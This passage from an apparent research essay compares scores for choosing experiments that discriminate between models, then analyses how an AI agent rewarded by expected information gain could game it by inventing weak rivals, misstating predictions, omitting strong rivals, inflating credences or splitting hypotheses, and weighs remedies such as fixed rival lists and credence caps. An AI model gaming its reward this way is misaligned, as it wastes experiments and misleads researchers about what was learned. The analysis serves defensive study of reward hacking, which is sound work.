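| Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti | 1,806 | 1,006 |
| Akaike weights | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 2 bits |

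Buzzi-Ferraris (2010) replied that lumping can be sensible, because separating two groups of models completely may be more useful than separating all of them partially. The thermometer example supports this when the measurements are poor. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20 degrees instead of 1, the EIG is 0.32 bits for the test with two clusters and 0.20 bits for the evenly spaced one. The score based on Akaike weights also becomes higher for the clustered test.

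Sometimes no experiment can separate the models within a group. In one of Olofsson and colleagues' simulations, the true model of a biochemical network and one of its three rivals often made predictions that differed by less than the noise. Box and Hill's procedure identified the true model in only 16% of the runs. When Olofsson and colleagues removed that rival, the figure rose to 89.5%.

Lumping is therefore a fault mainly when the measurements are precise enough to separate all the models. Even then, the scores of Hunter and Reiner, Box and Hill, and Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti are all higher for the clustered test, because they keep rising as the clusters move further apart, past the point where the experiment is certain to show which cluster is right.

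### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not have this problem. It starts by mixing the models' predictions into one, with each model's likelihoods weighted by its credence:

JS(x) = entropy of the mixed prediction − Σ pᵢ × entropy of model i's prediction

This is the second way of calculating EIG described earlier, so experiment A again scores 0.119 bits and experiment B scores zero. In *Optimal experiment design for model selection in biochemical networks*, Vanlier, Tiemann and colleagues (2014) used the divergence to choose which substance in a cell to measure and when. They note that it equals the information an outcome carries about which model is true if the true model is on the list. If it isn't, the divergence only measures how well the experiment separates the listed models.

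The score cannot exceed the entropy of the credences, so it is at most 1 bit for two models and 2 bits for four. It also limits how often the experimenter will pick the wrong model, because the error rate is at most half the entropy that remains on average after the experiment, a bound used in *Optimizing Experimental Design for Comparing Models of Brain Function* (Daunizeau, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2011). For experiment A that limit is 0.881 / 2 = 0.44. The actual error rate is 0.3 for someone who always picks the more probable hypothesis after one run.

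The divergence compares whole distributions rather than average predictions, so it can detect differences that a comparison of averages would miss. Vanlier and colleagues illustrate this with two measurements that have almost the same range of predicted values under both models. Either measurement alone would not help separate the models, but the models predict different relations between the two quantities, so measuring both would help.

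The divergence is hard to compute because it has no exact formula, even when every model predicts a bell curve. Vanlier and colleagues estimated it from many simulated outcomes, and Olofsson and colleagues replaced Shannon's entropy with a related measure that gives an exact formula.

### How much the choice of score matters

Olofsson and colleagues compared their version with three older scores on simulated data from four models of ammonia synthesis. All four scores took about the same number of experiments under the same rule for declaring a winner. Changing the rule made a much bigger difference. With their own score, they needed an average of 22 experiments if they stopped when one model's credence reached 99.9%, but fewer than 7 if they stopped when its Akaike weight reached 99.9%. Both averages cover only the runs that found the true model.

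The faster rule was less reliable on another problem, with four models of chemical reaction rates. Combined with the score based on Akaike weights, it selected the wrong model in 38% of runs. Box and Hill's score and credences selected the wrong model in 14%. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti's score and chi-squared test did so in only 5%, but were inconclusive in 31%. Even with a good score for choosing experiments, a careful rule for when to believe the result is still necessary.

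### What the formulas take as given

All of these scores require a list of models written in advance. Some give less weight to models with low credence, but others count every pair of models equally, so a weak rival can affect the score as much as a serious one. The person or program that supplies the list must usually also supply the models' predictions, and often the weights.

| Score | List | Weights | Predictions |
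|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter and Reiner | Taken as given | None; every pair counts equally | One predicted value per model |
| Box and Hill | Taken as given | Current credences | Predicted values with their uncertainty |
| Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti | Taken as given, but the chi-squared test can remove models | None; every pair counts equally | Predicted values with their uncertainty |
| T-optimality | Taken as given, with one model assumed true | None for two models; optional for more | Fixed for the assumed true model; refitted for the rival |
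| KL-optimality | Taken as given, with one model assumed true | None for two models; optional for more | Full likelihoods, refitted for the rival |
| Akaike weights | Taken as given, and assumed to contain a good model | Prior probabilities, with a penalty for extra parameters | Predicted values with their uncertainty |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (EIG) | Taken as given | Current credences | Full likelihoods |

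## How an agent gains reward by writing weak rivals

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) found that language models were effective at proposing and revising hypotheses, but that the experiments they proposed did not consistently beat random guesses. It therefore makes sense for a model to write the rival hypotheses and for a formula to pick the experiment. This becomes risky when the formula's score is also the model's reward, because the model has some control over that score through the rivals it writes.

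### One weak rival, step by step

Suppose H1 and H2 are two serious explanations of how a strain of yeast resists caffeine. As before, experiment A is a noisy test with a positive result probability of 0.7 under H1 and 0.3 under H2. Experiment B checks whether the yeast grows on ordinary sugar, and both hypotheses give a positive result a probability of 0.99. (This example and the calculations that follow are invented for illustration and don't come from a published experiment.)

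The agent now adds a third hypothesis, S, that the yeast cannot live on sugar. S is a weak rival because no biologist would believe it and an overnight culture would refute it. Under S, a positive result in B has a probability of only 0.01. S has no bearing on caffeine, so a positive result in A has a probability of 0.5.

With S on the list, Hunter and Reiner's sums of squared differences become:

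A: (0.7 − 0.3)² + (0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.24

B: (0.99 − 0.99)² + (0.99 − 0.01)² + (0.99 − 0.01)² = 0 + 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92

Expected information gain (EIG) leads to the same choice if the three hypotheses have equal credence. In A, the overall probability of a positive result is (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5, so the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the true hypothesis would leave an average of (0.881 + 0.881 + 1) / 3 = 0.921 bits, so the EIG is 0.079 bits. In B, the overall probability is (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.663, so the outcome has 0.922 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the true hypothesis would leave 0.081 bits, so the EIG is 0.841 bits.

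| Score | List of rivals | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter and Reiner | H1, H2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Hunter and Reiner | H1, H2, S | 0.24 | 1.92 |
| EIG | H1, H2 | 0.119 bits | 0 bits |
| EIG | H1, H2, S | 0.079 bits | 0.841 bits |

The agent therefore runs B, which still cannot help decide between H1 and H2. All of B's 0.841 bits are about whether S is true. A's score has fallen from 0.119 to 0.079 bits because A is informative only if S is false, which has a probability of two thirds.

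The yeast grows, as everyone expected. By Bayes' rule, the credence in S falls to 0.005, leaving H1 and H2 at 0.4975 each. The entropy was 1 bit before the agent wrote S. Adding S raised it to 1.58 bits, and running B lowered it to 1.04. The agent therefore earned a reward for removing uncertainty that it had added without penalty.

The agent gains reward from S only once if it keeps its updated credences. Repeating B would now have an EIG of 0.03 bits, less than A's 0.12, so the agent needs a new weak rival for each useless test. These are easy to find, and the next could be the hypothesis that the yeast glows in the dark.

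### Why waiting for the result doesn't help

A reward based on actual results might seem safer, because the results keep going against the weak rivals. But an appendix by Kriz and colleagues contains a formula that shows why this fails. Their realised reward is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability that the true hypothesis gave to the result, and the denominator is the probability that the whole list gave to it, averaged over the current credences. They work out the average reward when the hypotheses that are true in training differ from those on the list:

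average reward = EIG over the hypotheses that can be true + KL(real prediction, list's prediction)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Box and Hill's score. Suppose either H1 or H2 is true, with equal chances, and the agent has added S to the list. For B, the EIG over H1 and H2 is zero. The real probability of a positive result is 0.99, but S lowers the list's prediction to 0.663. The divergence, and so B's average reward, is 0.99 × log₂(0.99 / 0.663) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01 / 0.337) = 0.52 bits. For A, the real probability and the list's prediction are both 0.5, so the divergence is zero and the average reward is just the EIG over H1 and H2, 0.119 bits. B still earns more than four times as much as A.

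Kriz and colleagues derived the formula for a different reason, which was to save computation by training on fewer hidden targets than the list contained. The extra term appears whenever the list predicts badly, whatever the cause.

### Five ways to raise the score

Besides inventing a rival, an agent can raise its score by misstating what a real rival predicts, leaving out a strong rival, overstating a rival's credence, or splitting one rival into several. The table gives an example of each. Credences are equal except in the rows on overstating a credence, where H1 and H2 share the credence not given to S.

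| What the agent does | EIG of A, in bits | EIG of B, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lists H1 and H2 honestly | 0.12 | 0 |
| Invents S | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Misstates H2's probability of a positive result in B as 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Leaves out H2 and lists only H1 and S | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Gives S an honest credence of 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Overstates the credence in S as 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Splits S into two hypotheses | 0.06 | 0.92 |

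Misstating a prediction is hard to spot because the hypotheses listed are all credible. It can also raise the score of a good experiment. If the agent claims that a positive result in A has probability 0.9 under H1 and 0.1 under H2, the EIG of A rises from 0.12 to 0.53 bits. The agent still runs the right experiment, but one positive result raises its credence in H1 to 0.9, when the correct figure is 0.7.

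Leaving out H2 does more damage to the conclusion. With only H1 and S on the list, a positive result in B raises the credence in H1 from 0.5 to 0.99. The agent would report near certainty about H1 after an experiment that couldn't distinguish H1 from H2, its only serious rival.

An agent can also gain reward by omitting a strong rival, even when adding weak ones can't raise the score. With several rivals, T-optimality counts only the one closest to the model assumed true. If that model is H1 and H2 is on the list of rivals, B scores zero however many weak rivals the agent adds. If the agent removes H2 and leaves S, B scores 0.96.

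In this example, the agent needs to overstate its credence in S only slightly, because B overtakes A once the stated credence passes about 2%. Giving weak rivals low credence is one proposed remedy, but it depends on somebody reporting the credences accurately.

An agent can gain reward by splitting a hypothesis when every hypothesis on the list gets the same weight. For example, it could replace S with two hypotheses, that the yeast cannot absorb sugar and that the yeast cannot digest sugar. Together they would have half the credence, where S alone had a third, and Hunter and Reiner's score for B would double to 3.84.

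### Intent and training

An agent could take any of these routes on purpose, but it would have to know how the score works, foresee which experiment a change to the list would favour, and make the change for that reason. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses a general form of this behaviour, in which an agent influences its reward function in a way that breaks the conditions its designers intended. A standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that tampering is a means to more reward. Whether writing S counts as tampering depends on what one includes in the reward function, because the agent changes the list that goes into the formula but not the formula itself.

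*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a way to remove the incentive in agents that plan ahead. The agent simulates the consequences of each plan and evaluates them with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. Here, the agent would score the plan "add S and run B" using the current list, H1 and H2. That plan would earn nothing, while running A would earn 0.119 bits. The agent would therefore have no reason to write S, but it would also have no reason to add a good third hypothesis.

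Training can produce the same behaviour without the model planning it. Suppose a model repeatedly writes a list of hypotheses and picks an experiment, and one attempt in fifty happens to include a silly rival and the check that refutes it. That attempt scores 0.84 while the others score 0.12, so the update makes similar attempts more likely. After enough updates, silly rivals become common, even if the model doesn't understand why they raise its score.

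Misstated predictions and overstated credences can arise most easily in this way, because they are numbers, which can drift a little at a time. Even moving H2's probability in B from 0.99 to 0.9 earns 0.03 bits. Omission can develop because lists without H2 score well and so become more frequent. Chance variation followed by selection can also lead an agent to invent S to suit a particular experiment, although this looks the most deliberate.

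Splitting can happen without intent or training. A list of 200 animals that Kriz and colleagues used to calculate rewards includes both "honey bee" and "honeybee". It also has twelve entries for tigers, including the Siberian tiger and the Amur tiger, which are the same animal. When every entry has equal weight, the extra tiger entries make questions about tigers more valuable, though nobody intended this.

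An agent that trains on the score can therefore take any of the five routes without intending to. Intent matters more when the agent's weights are fixed. The agent may still write a weak rival by mistake, but without intent we have no reason to expect its mistakes to raise its score.

### When training changes the yardstick

Kriz and colleagues also give a formal account of what happens when the model in training supplies the hypotheses or likelihoods used to score it. Let φ stand for the model's weights and τ for one complete run, with all its experiments and results. The model produces run τ with probability p(τ) and earns reward R(τ). The average reward that training tries to raise is:

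J = Σ p(τ) × R(τ)

The weights affect p(τ), because they determine which experiments the model chooses. If the model's own probabilities define the reward, the weights affect R(τ) as well. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. By the product rule of calculus, the gradient of J has two parts:

∇J = Σ R(τ) × ∇p(τ) + Σ p(τ) × ∇R(τ)

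Since ∇p(τ) equals p(τ) × ∇log p(τ), both parts can be written as averages over the model's runs:

∇J = average of [R(τ) × ∇log p(τ)] + average of [∇R(τ)]

Kriz and colleagues call the first part the "policy-selection effect". It makes high-scoring runs more likely, which improves the choice of experiments as judged by the current score. The other part, which they call the "reward-model effect", changes the weights so that the same runs score higher.

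A small example has only two adjustable numbers. The agent runs A with probability q and otherwise runs B. Only H1 and H2 are on the list, and the agent states their predictions for A correctly. For B, it states that H2 gives a positive result a probability of m, when the honest figure is 0.99. With Hunter and Reiner's score, the average reward is:

J = q × 0.16 + (1 − q) × (0.99 − m)²

Suppose q is 0.5 and m is 0.9, which is a minor mistake. Raising q by 0.01 raises the average reward by about 0.0015. This policy-selection effect leads the agent towards the useful experiment. Lowering m by 0.01 raises the average reward by about 0.001. This reward-model effect makes the mistake worse. If m falls below 0.59, B scores higher than A, and the policy-selection effect then favours B too. Training may never get that far, because the more often the agent runs A, the less it gains from lowering m.

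If the hypotheses and likelihoods come from outside the model, R(τ) doesn't depend on the model's weights and the reward-model effect disappears. Kriz and colleagues argue on this basis for their own method, which uses a fixed list of hypotheses and a separate model to supply the likelihoods. They want the objective to stay the same during training, and they do not discuss weak rivals.

The derivation needs qualifying for weak rivals, because common training algorithms follow only part of this gradient. Group Relative Policy Optimisation, which Hartmann and colleagues and Kriz and colleagues use, treats each score as a fixed number and applies only the policy-selection effect. In Hartmann and colleagues' system, the scoring standard can still shift because the same weights produce the questions, the candidate answers and the likelihoods. But this shift is a side effect that the update does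 not steer towards higher scores.

The other qualification makes the problem worse. If the output that training rewards includes the list of rivals, writing S is an action like any other, and the policy-selection effect is enough to reinforce it even though the formula never changes.

### How exposed existing systems are

Hartmann and colleagues' method leaves the most room for these problems. In its games of 20 Questions, the software calculates the EIG from 15 of the model's own candidate answers, picked at random and weighted equally. As in the earlier *BED-LLM* (2025), it first removes candidates that contradict the answers so far, but it cannot remove those that only a future question would refute. If 7 of the 15 candidates for a hidden animal were plants, the model would earn almost one bit for asking "Is it a plant?"

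The rest of the reward counteracts this. A larger model with fixed weights is given the hidden thing and answers the questions. The model in training earns 5 points for naming the thing and loses 1 point for any other question, summed over the current question and the next two. But early in a game, the model may be unable to guess correctly within three questions. Every question then gets the same penalty, and only the EIG distinguishes good questions from bad ones.

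Hartmann and colleagues trained two models, and the smaller one more than doubled its success rate, so its questions did not become useless. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model with this method but without the points for winning, it did no better than the untrained model unless they let it reason before each question. They suggest that the model's own probabilities were poor. Poor probabilities would distort the reward in the same way as misstated predictions, whether or not training had made the probabilities worse.

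In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) reward a question by how much its answer raises the log probability that the model gives to the correct solution, which the training software knows. The method uses no list of rivals, and an invented rival would not raise that probability, but the reward still depends on the model's own beliefs. Training worked best when this reward had a weight of 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 or more. Auzina and colleagues attribute the best weight to a difference in scale, since the belief reward has no upper limit and the reward for winning does. The collapse is therefore only weak evidence that the model had learned to distort its beliefs.

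Their reward also doesn't penalize a fall in the model's belief. In principle, a model whose belief in the correct solution fell from 0.1 to 0.01 and then recovered would earn a reward for the recovery. An agent that writes S and then refutes it gains reward in the same way.

A system that doesn't train on the score can still waste experiments on a bad hypothesis. Kabra and colleagues measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the logarithms of the candidates' predictions, weighting all candidates equally. Suppose four candidates predict 10, 20, 20 and 40 in one experiment, and 10, 10, 10 and 10,000 in another. The standard deviations are 0.21 and 1.30, so the second experiment scores six times as high because of a single outlier. The software discards candidates that are clearly nonsensical given the existing data, but a candidate can fit those data and still make absurd predictions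 in other experiments. Because the language models aren't trained on the score, this should happen only by accident.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) limits the language model to proposing equations. Ordinary software fits them, calculates their predictions and weights them by how well they explain the data, so the language model cannot misstate a prediction or overstate a credence. The language model also proposes new equations only when the best existing one predicts poorly. It could still propose a weak rival, leave out a strong one or submit near-duplicates.

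Weighting hypotheses by the data does not remove a weak rival that hasn't been tested against the data. Murphy gives all models equal prior weight by default. If H1, H2 and S start with equal credence and experiment A comes out positive three times, their credences become 0.69, 0.05 and 0.25. S, the weak rival, now has more credence than H2, the serious one, because its vague prediction of 0.5 fits the results better than H2's prediction of 0.3. Experiment B has an EIG of 0.74 bits and A has 0.04, so the software would choose B. One positive result in B would then cut the credence in S to 0.003.

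## The view that the rivals should be fixed in advance

The most direct remedy for weak rivals is to have people, or software that the agent doesn't control, write the rival hypotheses before the agent starts work. The agent then earns its discrimination reward only by choosing experiments that distinguish between those hypotheses.

### What a fixed list prevents

In the caffeine example, if the list is fixed at H1 and H2, experiment A scores 0.119 bits and experiment B scores zero. The agent can still think of S, the hypothesis that the yeast cannot live on sugar, but writing it down changes neither score. To score higher, the agent has to find a better experiment than A. Fixing the list works whether the agent would have invented S on purpose or just learned to during training, so nobody has to judge its intentions.

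A fixed list also stops the agent from leaving out H2 or splitting one rival into several, but it doesn't stop the agent from misstating probabilities. If the agent still supplies the likelihoods, it can claim that a positive result in B has probability 0.5 under H2, and B then earns 0.28 bits. A complete version of this view therefore also fixes the predictions and starting credences independently of the agent.

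Fixing all of these removes the reward-model effect. It also lets designers compare two agents, or the same agent before and after training, on one scale.

Outsiders can audit a published list before any agent trains on it. The duplicate entries for honey bees in the list that Kriz and colleagues used are easy to find because the whole list is in their appendix. If a model wrote a new list for every question, an auditor would have to inspect thousands of them.

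### A list of 287 rivals from cosmology

Most cosmologists think the universe went through a burst of very rapid expansion, called inflation, in its first instants. Theorists have published hundreds of versions of this idea. In the simplest ones, a single field drives the expansion, and each version has its own formula for the field's energy. The catalogue *Encyclopædia Inflationaris*, first published in 2013, collects these versions. Its compilers, Martin, Ringeval and Vennin, tested 287 models from the second edition against recent data in *Cosmic Inflation at the Crossroads* (2024).

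Martin and colleagues had to make many decisions when compiling the models. They included only models with one slowly changing field, because the data don't yet require anything more complicated. Most formulas contain adjustable numbers, and they chose a range for each from the theory behind it. If the theory didn't give even a rough size, they spread the probability evenly over several orders of magnitude. Most published models also leave reheating, the period just after inflation, largely unspecified, although it affects what astronomers should see, so they averaged over a wide range of possibilities. They then used one code library to compute every model's predictions in the same way.

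Each model started with a credence of 1/287. The data, mainly from maps of the oldest light in the universe, counted strongly against more than 40% of the models. The data were at least 150 times less probable under these models than under the best one. About 20% of the models did nearly as well as the best.

The second edition added 113 models. Martin and colleagues also dropped 19 they had tested in an earlier round, mostly because these fitted badly and needed implausibly precise settings.

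Other researchers have reused the catalogue. *Encyclopædia Curvatonis*, by Vennin, Koyama and Wands (2015), extends the public code library to cases that involve a second field. *Discrepancies between observational data and theoretical forecast* (2015) takes its models and parameter ranges from the first edition and tests them with separate calculations.

Cosmologists have also used models from the catalogue to compare possible experiments. In *The decisive future of inflation*, Hardwick, Vennin and Wands (2018) scored six hypothetical surveys of the sky by how likely each would be to rule out one model in favour of another. They concluded that astronomers would learn more from a sharper measurement of how the early ripples in density varied with size than from a sharper measurement of early gravitational waves. Comparing hundreds of models would have taken too much computing (287 models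 make 41,041 pairs), so they chose five to represent the rest, which make only 10 pairs. The choice of rivals therefore still depended on their judgement, and a different five might have favoured a different survey.

The catalogue can also contain the equivalent of a split hypothesis. One formula, the generalized double well, has eight entries that differ only in the values allowed for its adjustable numbers. If every entry gets equal credence, this formula starts with eight times the credence of a formula with one entry. Unlike an agent that splits a hypothesis, the compilers earn no reward for doing so.

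### Training a model on a fixed list of animals

Kriz and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, to play 20 Questions with a fixed list of 200 animals. They used a much larger model, GPT-5, to estimate the likelihoods.

Training started from 1,200 unfinished games that GPT-5 had played. At each starting point, the small model made eight attempts to reason in writing and then ask a question. For each question, GPT-5 estimated the probability of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for the animals on the list. The software gave every animal the same starting credence, updated the credences on the answers so far and scored the question by its EIG. Training reinforced both the reasoning and the questions in the better attempts, with no reward for winning the game.

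Half of the 200 animals on the list were hidden answers in training, and the tests used others from the list. The trained model identified the animal within 20 questions in 43.3% of games. It also beat the untrained model on plants, celebrities and countries, solving 40.7% of games on plants and 17.3% on celebrities.

Training the reasoning seems to have mattered. The untrained model solved fewer games when it reasoned before each question than when it didn't. A version trained to ask questions without reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants.

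Kriz and colleagues also trained a separate model on three lists of 50 diseases and had it question simulated patients. GPT-5 then made the diagnosis from the answers. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases whose diagnoses were not on the training list, and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties. Those gains are four and five extra correct diagnoses, so they are weak evidence that the skill carries over to medicine.

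Another experiment shows a limit of EIG that remains even with a perfect list. In an artificial diagnosis game with 32 diseases, one test gives no information about the disease but reveals which other tests will be useful. A model trained on the EIG of its next test alone didn't learn to use this test, and its five tests identified the disease in 30.2% of cases. A model trained on the EIG of two tests in a row learned to run it first and reached 75.0%. Looking ahead helped much less in 20 Questions. A scientific agent could likewise undervalue calibrating an instrument, since calibration by itself doesn't separate any theories.

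### Lists that come from a model's own beliefs

The alternative is to let a language model supply the possible answers as it goes. *BED-LLM* describes a way to do this without any training. Before each question, the model writes a varied batch of candidate answers, and the software filters out those that contradict the replies to earlier questions. The model also proposes several questions, and the software picks the one with the highest expected information gain (EIG).

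This worked well for all six language models in the study. GPT-4o, for example, identified 93% of hidden animals with the method and 45% when it simply asked its own questions. The average gain across all models and categories was 37.4 percentage points. Nobody had to know the possible answers beforehand, which is an advantage in science.

The method depends heavily on cleaning up the model's beliefs. With raw beliefs, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell to 25%. Raw beliefs tend to bunch together. In one test, most of 200 separate guesses at a famous person were one of a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. Raw beliefs can also contradict the evidence. GPT-4o-mini still suggested Rosa Parks after learning that a hidden person was male.

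Hartmann and colleagues trained models on rewards computed from this kind of list, a method they call ASIG. Their training set had 1,000 things in 20 categories, such as fruit and musical instruments. They left out the EIG reward for the first half of training because the models rarely guessed and had to learn to. They then tested two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on animals and plants, which were not training categories.

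| Model size | Hidden things | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | Plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14 billion parameters | Animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | Plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

ASIG improved on the untrained model in every row of the table, and it played 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. These results suggest that a model's own beliefs can be a useful measure. But ASIG also rewards winning, and Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work. The smaller model learned to name specific answers earlier in the game, which could explain part of its gain.

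Kriz and colleagues ran both methods on their own small model, without ASIG's reward for winning. Their fixed-list model solved more games than either in most categories, though ASIG with reasoning did about as well on celebrities. They plot the other two methods' solve rates without printing the figures, but they do give running times. A game took 38.9 seconds with their model and 2,376 seconds with BED-LLM, 61 times as long. A training step took 47.3 seconds for their model and 136.3 seconds for ASIG.

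The computation saved during play comes from doing the calculations in training, as ASIG also does, not from the fixed list. The computation saved in training is better evidence for an outside list, because the software doesn't have to generate new candidates each time and can reuse earlier likelihoods.

The difference in solve rates is harder to interpret because the fixed-list model learned from GPT-5's likelihoods and had its reasoning trained, while ASIG used the small model's own likelihoods and trained only its questions. Isolating the effect of the list would require keeping the judge and the training the same and changing only who supplies the animals. Neither study measured how often a model wrote weak rivals, so the claim that a fixed list prevents them is still supported only by reasoning about how the reward works.

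### What happens when the list is too narrow

The main objection comes from another experiment by Kriz and colleagues. They trained one model with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals, and told both that the category was animals. The first model solved 41.3% of the test games on animals, and the second solved 16.7%. The second model's questions were also less informative, averaging 0.35 bits of EIG compared with 0.48 for the first.

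The question "Is it a mammal?" earned almost nothing on the mammals-only list but would earn a full bit on a list that was half mammals, if every answer were clear. Even when the hidden animal was a mammal, the model trained on mammals did worse than the model trained on varied animals.

The hidden animals in the training games were also all mammals, which may have caused part of the damage. Even so, the experiment shows how badly a fixed list can go wrong even when the agent doesn't cheat. In science, a gap in the list would be harder to notice, because nobody has a complete list of theories to compare it with. Statistical checks can sometimes show that no theory on the list fits, but they don't supply the missing one.

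### Outdated rivals and new theories

A published rival can still be weak. Martin and colleagues found that many newer inflation models explained the data no better than simple models proposed long before. Some had extra adjustable numbers that the data didn't justify, and others left out reheating and made poor predictions once reheating was included.

A model can also be reasonable when a theorist proposes it and become a weak rival later. Suppose an agent received the list of 287 models with equal credences and found an experiment that separated only the worst 40% from the rest. It would earn 0.97 bits for confirming what was already known from existing data. A fixed list therefore stops the agent from writing weak rivals, but the agent can still exploit weak rivals that other people wrote.

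Fixing the list also denies the agent credit for a good new idea. Suppose it thinks of a third serious explanation of caffeine resistance, H3, and an experiment D that would test it. A positive result in D has a probability of 0.9 if H3 is true and 0.1 if either H1 or H2 is true. D scores zero on the fixed list because its result has the same probability under H1 and H2. If H3 were on the list and all three had equal credence, D would score 0.48 bits, well above A. The rule makes writing H3 as pointless as writing S. This matters little in 20 Questions, but many of the most valuable results in science come from hypotheses that nobody had listed.

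### Larger lists, revisions and vetted additions

Supporters of fixed lists can reply that a longer list leaves fewer gaps. When Kriz and colleagues lengthened their list from 100 varied animals to 200, the solve rate on plants rose from 28.0% to 40.7%, but on animals it rose only from 41.3% to 43.3%. Length alone isn't enough, since the mammals-only list was as long as the varied list of 100. A longer list also takes more effort to use, because someone has to work out what each additional rival predicts.

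Designers could also revise the list on a schedule. The standard for rewards would then stay fixed between revisions, and everyone would know when it changed. Each revision could add new theories, remove duplicates and update the credences. In the inflation example, updating the credences with existing data would cut the reward for finding the same result again from 0.97 bits to less than a quarter of a bit. The harder part would be deciding when to revise. The inflation catalogue went about ten years between editions, but an agent that runs experiments every day could be working from an outdated list within weeks.

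A third reply is to let the agent propose rivals but have someone else decide which to add. The inflation catalogue already works roughly like this, with theorists proposing models and the compilers choosing which to include. A reviewer of the yeast hypotheses would reject S, because any laboratory that grows yeast on sugar has already refuted it, and could accept H3. The reviewer should not share in the agent's reward, and additions should count only from the next revision, so that the agent can't raise the score of an experiment it is about to run.

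This would restore some credit for new theories, but it would also bring back part of the original incentive. An agent that expects to be rewarded under the revised list would gain from proposing the weakest rival that the reviewer might accept. Reviewing also takes time. At ten minutes each, people would need about 320 hours to review the 1,933 hypotheses that Brunnsåker and colleagues' software derived about yeast. An automated reviewer would be faster, but the agent could learn which weak rivals it tends to accept.

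## The view that each rival should count in proportion to its credence

A reviewer who vets an agent's proposed rivals has to accept or reject each one. Credence weighting instead lets any rival join the list and weights each by its credence, so an improbable one has little effect on the score.

The argument for this view is Bayesian. Refuting a hypothesis that nobody believed teaches very little, because the credences hardly change. In the yeast example, experiment B earned 0.841 bits only because S, the hypothesis that the yeast cannot live on sugar, was given a third of the credence as one of three hypotheses on the list. Suppose instead that S has credence 0.01, and H1 and H2 have 0.495 each. A positive result in B then has probability 0.98 and lowers S only from 0.01 to 0.0001. A negative result would raise S to 0.5, but its probability is only 0.02. On average, B earns 0.06 bits and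 A earns 0.12, so the agent runs A, the useful test.

### A ceiling on what a weak rival can earn

This result doesn't depend on the details of B. Suppose a test separates a group of rivals, with total credence d, from the rest of the list and does nothing else. All the rivals inside the group predict the same thing, and so do all the rivals outside it. The most such a test can earn is:

h(d) = −d × log₂ d − (1 − d) × log₂ (1 − d)

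This is the entropy of a two-way split between d and 1 − d. To prove the limit, divide the entropy of the whole list into three parts:

entropy = h(d) + d × (entropy within the group) + (1 − d) × (entropy within the rest)

By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies every credence in the group by one factor and every credence outside it by another. The proportions within each part stay the same, so the two inner entropies don't change. The group's total credence may rise or fall, but its average over the possible results is still d. The last two terms therefore stay the same on average, and only the first can shrink. Since entropy is never negative, the first term can shrink by at most h(d).

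The ceiling is 0.081 bits for a credence of 1%, 0.011 bits for one in a thousand, and 0.00002 bits for one in a million. An agent cannot exceed these ceilings, however decisive it makes its useless test.

### Many weak rivals, fresh ones and cheap tests

The ceiling depends on the group's total credence, so an agent can raise the ceiling by adding more weak rivals. Ten rivals at 1% each total 10%, and one perfect test that refutes them all earns 0.47 bits. In this example, the total would have to stay below about 1.6% for A to beat every test of this kind. Designers therefore need to cap the total as well as the individual credences. They could reserve 1% for all unsupported additions, so that ten weak rivals get 0.1% each.

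| Situation | EIG of A, in bits | EIG of the useless test, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One weak rival at 1%, tested by B | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| One weak rival at 1%, perfect test | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ten weak rivals at 1% each, one perfect test refutes all | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Ten weak rivals sharing 1%, one perfect test refutes all | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| New weak rival at 1%, tested by B after three positive results in A | 0.03 | 0.06 |

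The last row shows a problem that arises later in an investigation. After three positive results in A, the agent is fairly sure of H1, and another run of A is worth only 0.03 bits. Adding a new weak rival at 1% then makes the reward for B larger than the reward for A, and the agent can do the same with another rival the next day. To prevent this, the reserve has to last for the whole investigation, with no refill when the agent refutes a hypothesis. The agent can then earn at most 0.114 bits in total, on average, from ten weak rivals that share 1%, even if it tests them one at a time.

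Cost can also undo the benefit of low weights, because designers with a limited budget may want to reward information per dollar. If A costs ten times as much as B, an overnight culture, then B earns five times as much per dollar as A, even with S at 1%.

### A weighted score with no ceiling

Box and Hill's score also uses credences, but it has no ceiling, because the divergence between two rivals' predictions can grow without limit.

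Suppose S still has a credence of 1%, but the probability of a positive result in B is 0.9999 under H1 and H2 and 0.0001 under S. For S and either serious hypothesis, the divergences in the two directions add up to 26.57 bits. Each of these two pairs has a weight of 0.495 × 0.01 = 0.00495, so B scores 2 × 0.00495 × 26.57 = 0.263. This is higher than A's score of 0.242, even though B is useless. With the original probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, B would have scored only 0.129. The agent can therefore raise this score by making S's prediction more extreme, whereas the EIG of the more extreme B is still only 0.080 bits. Weighting by credence protects against weak rivals only when the formula has a limit, as EIG does.

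### Credences from the agent itself

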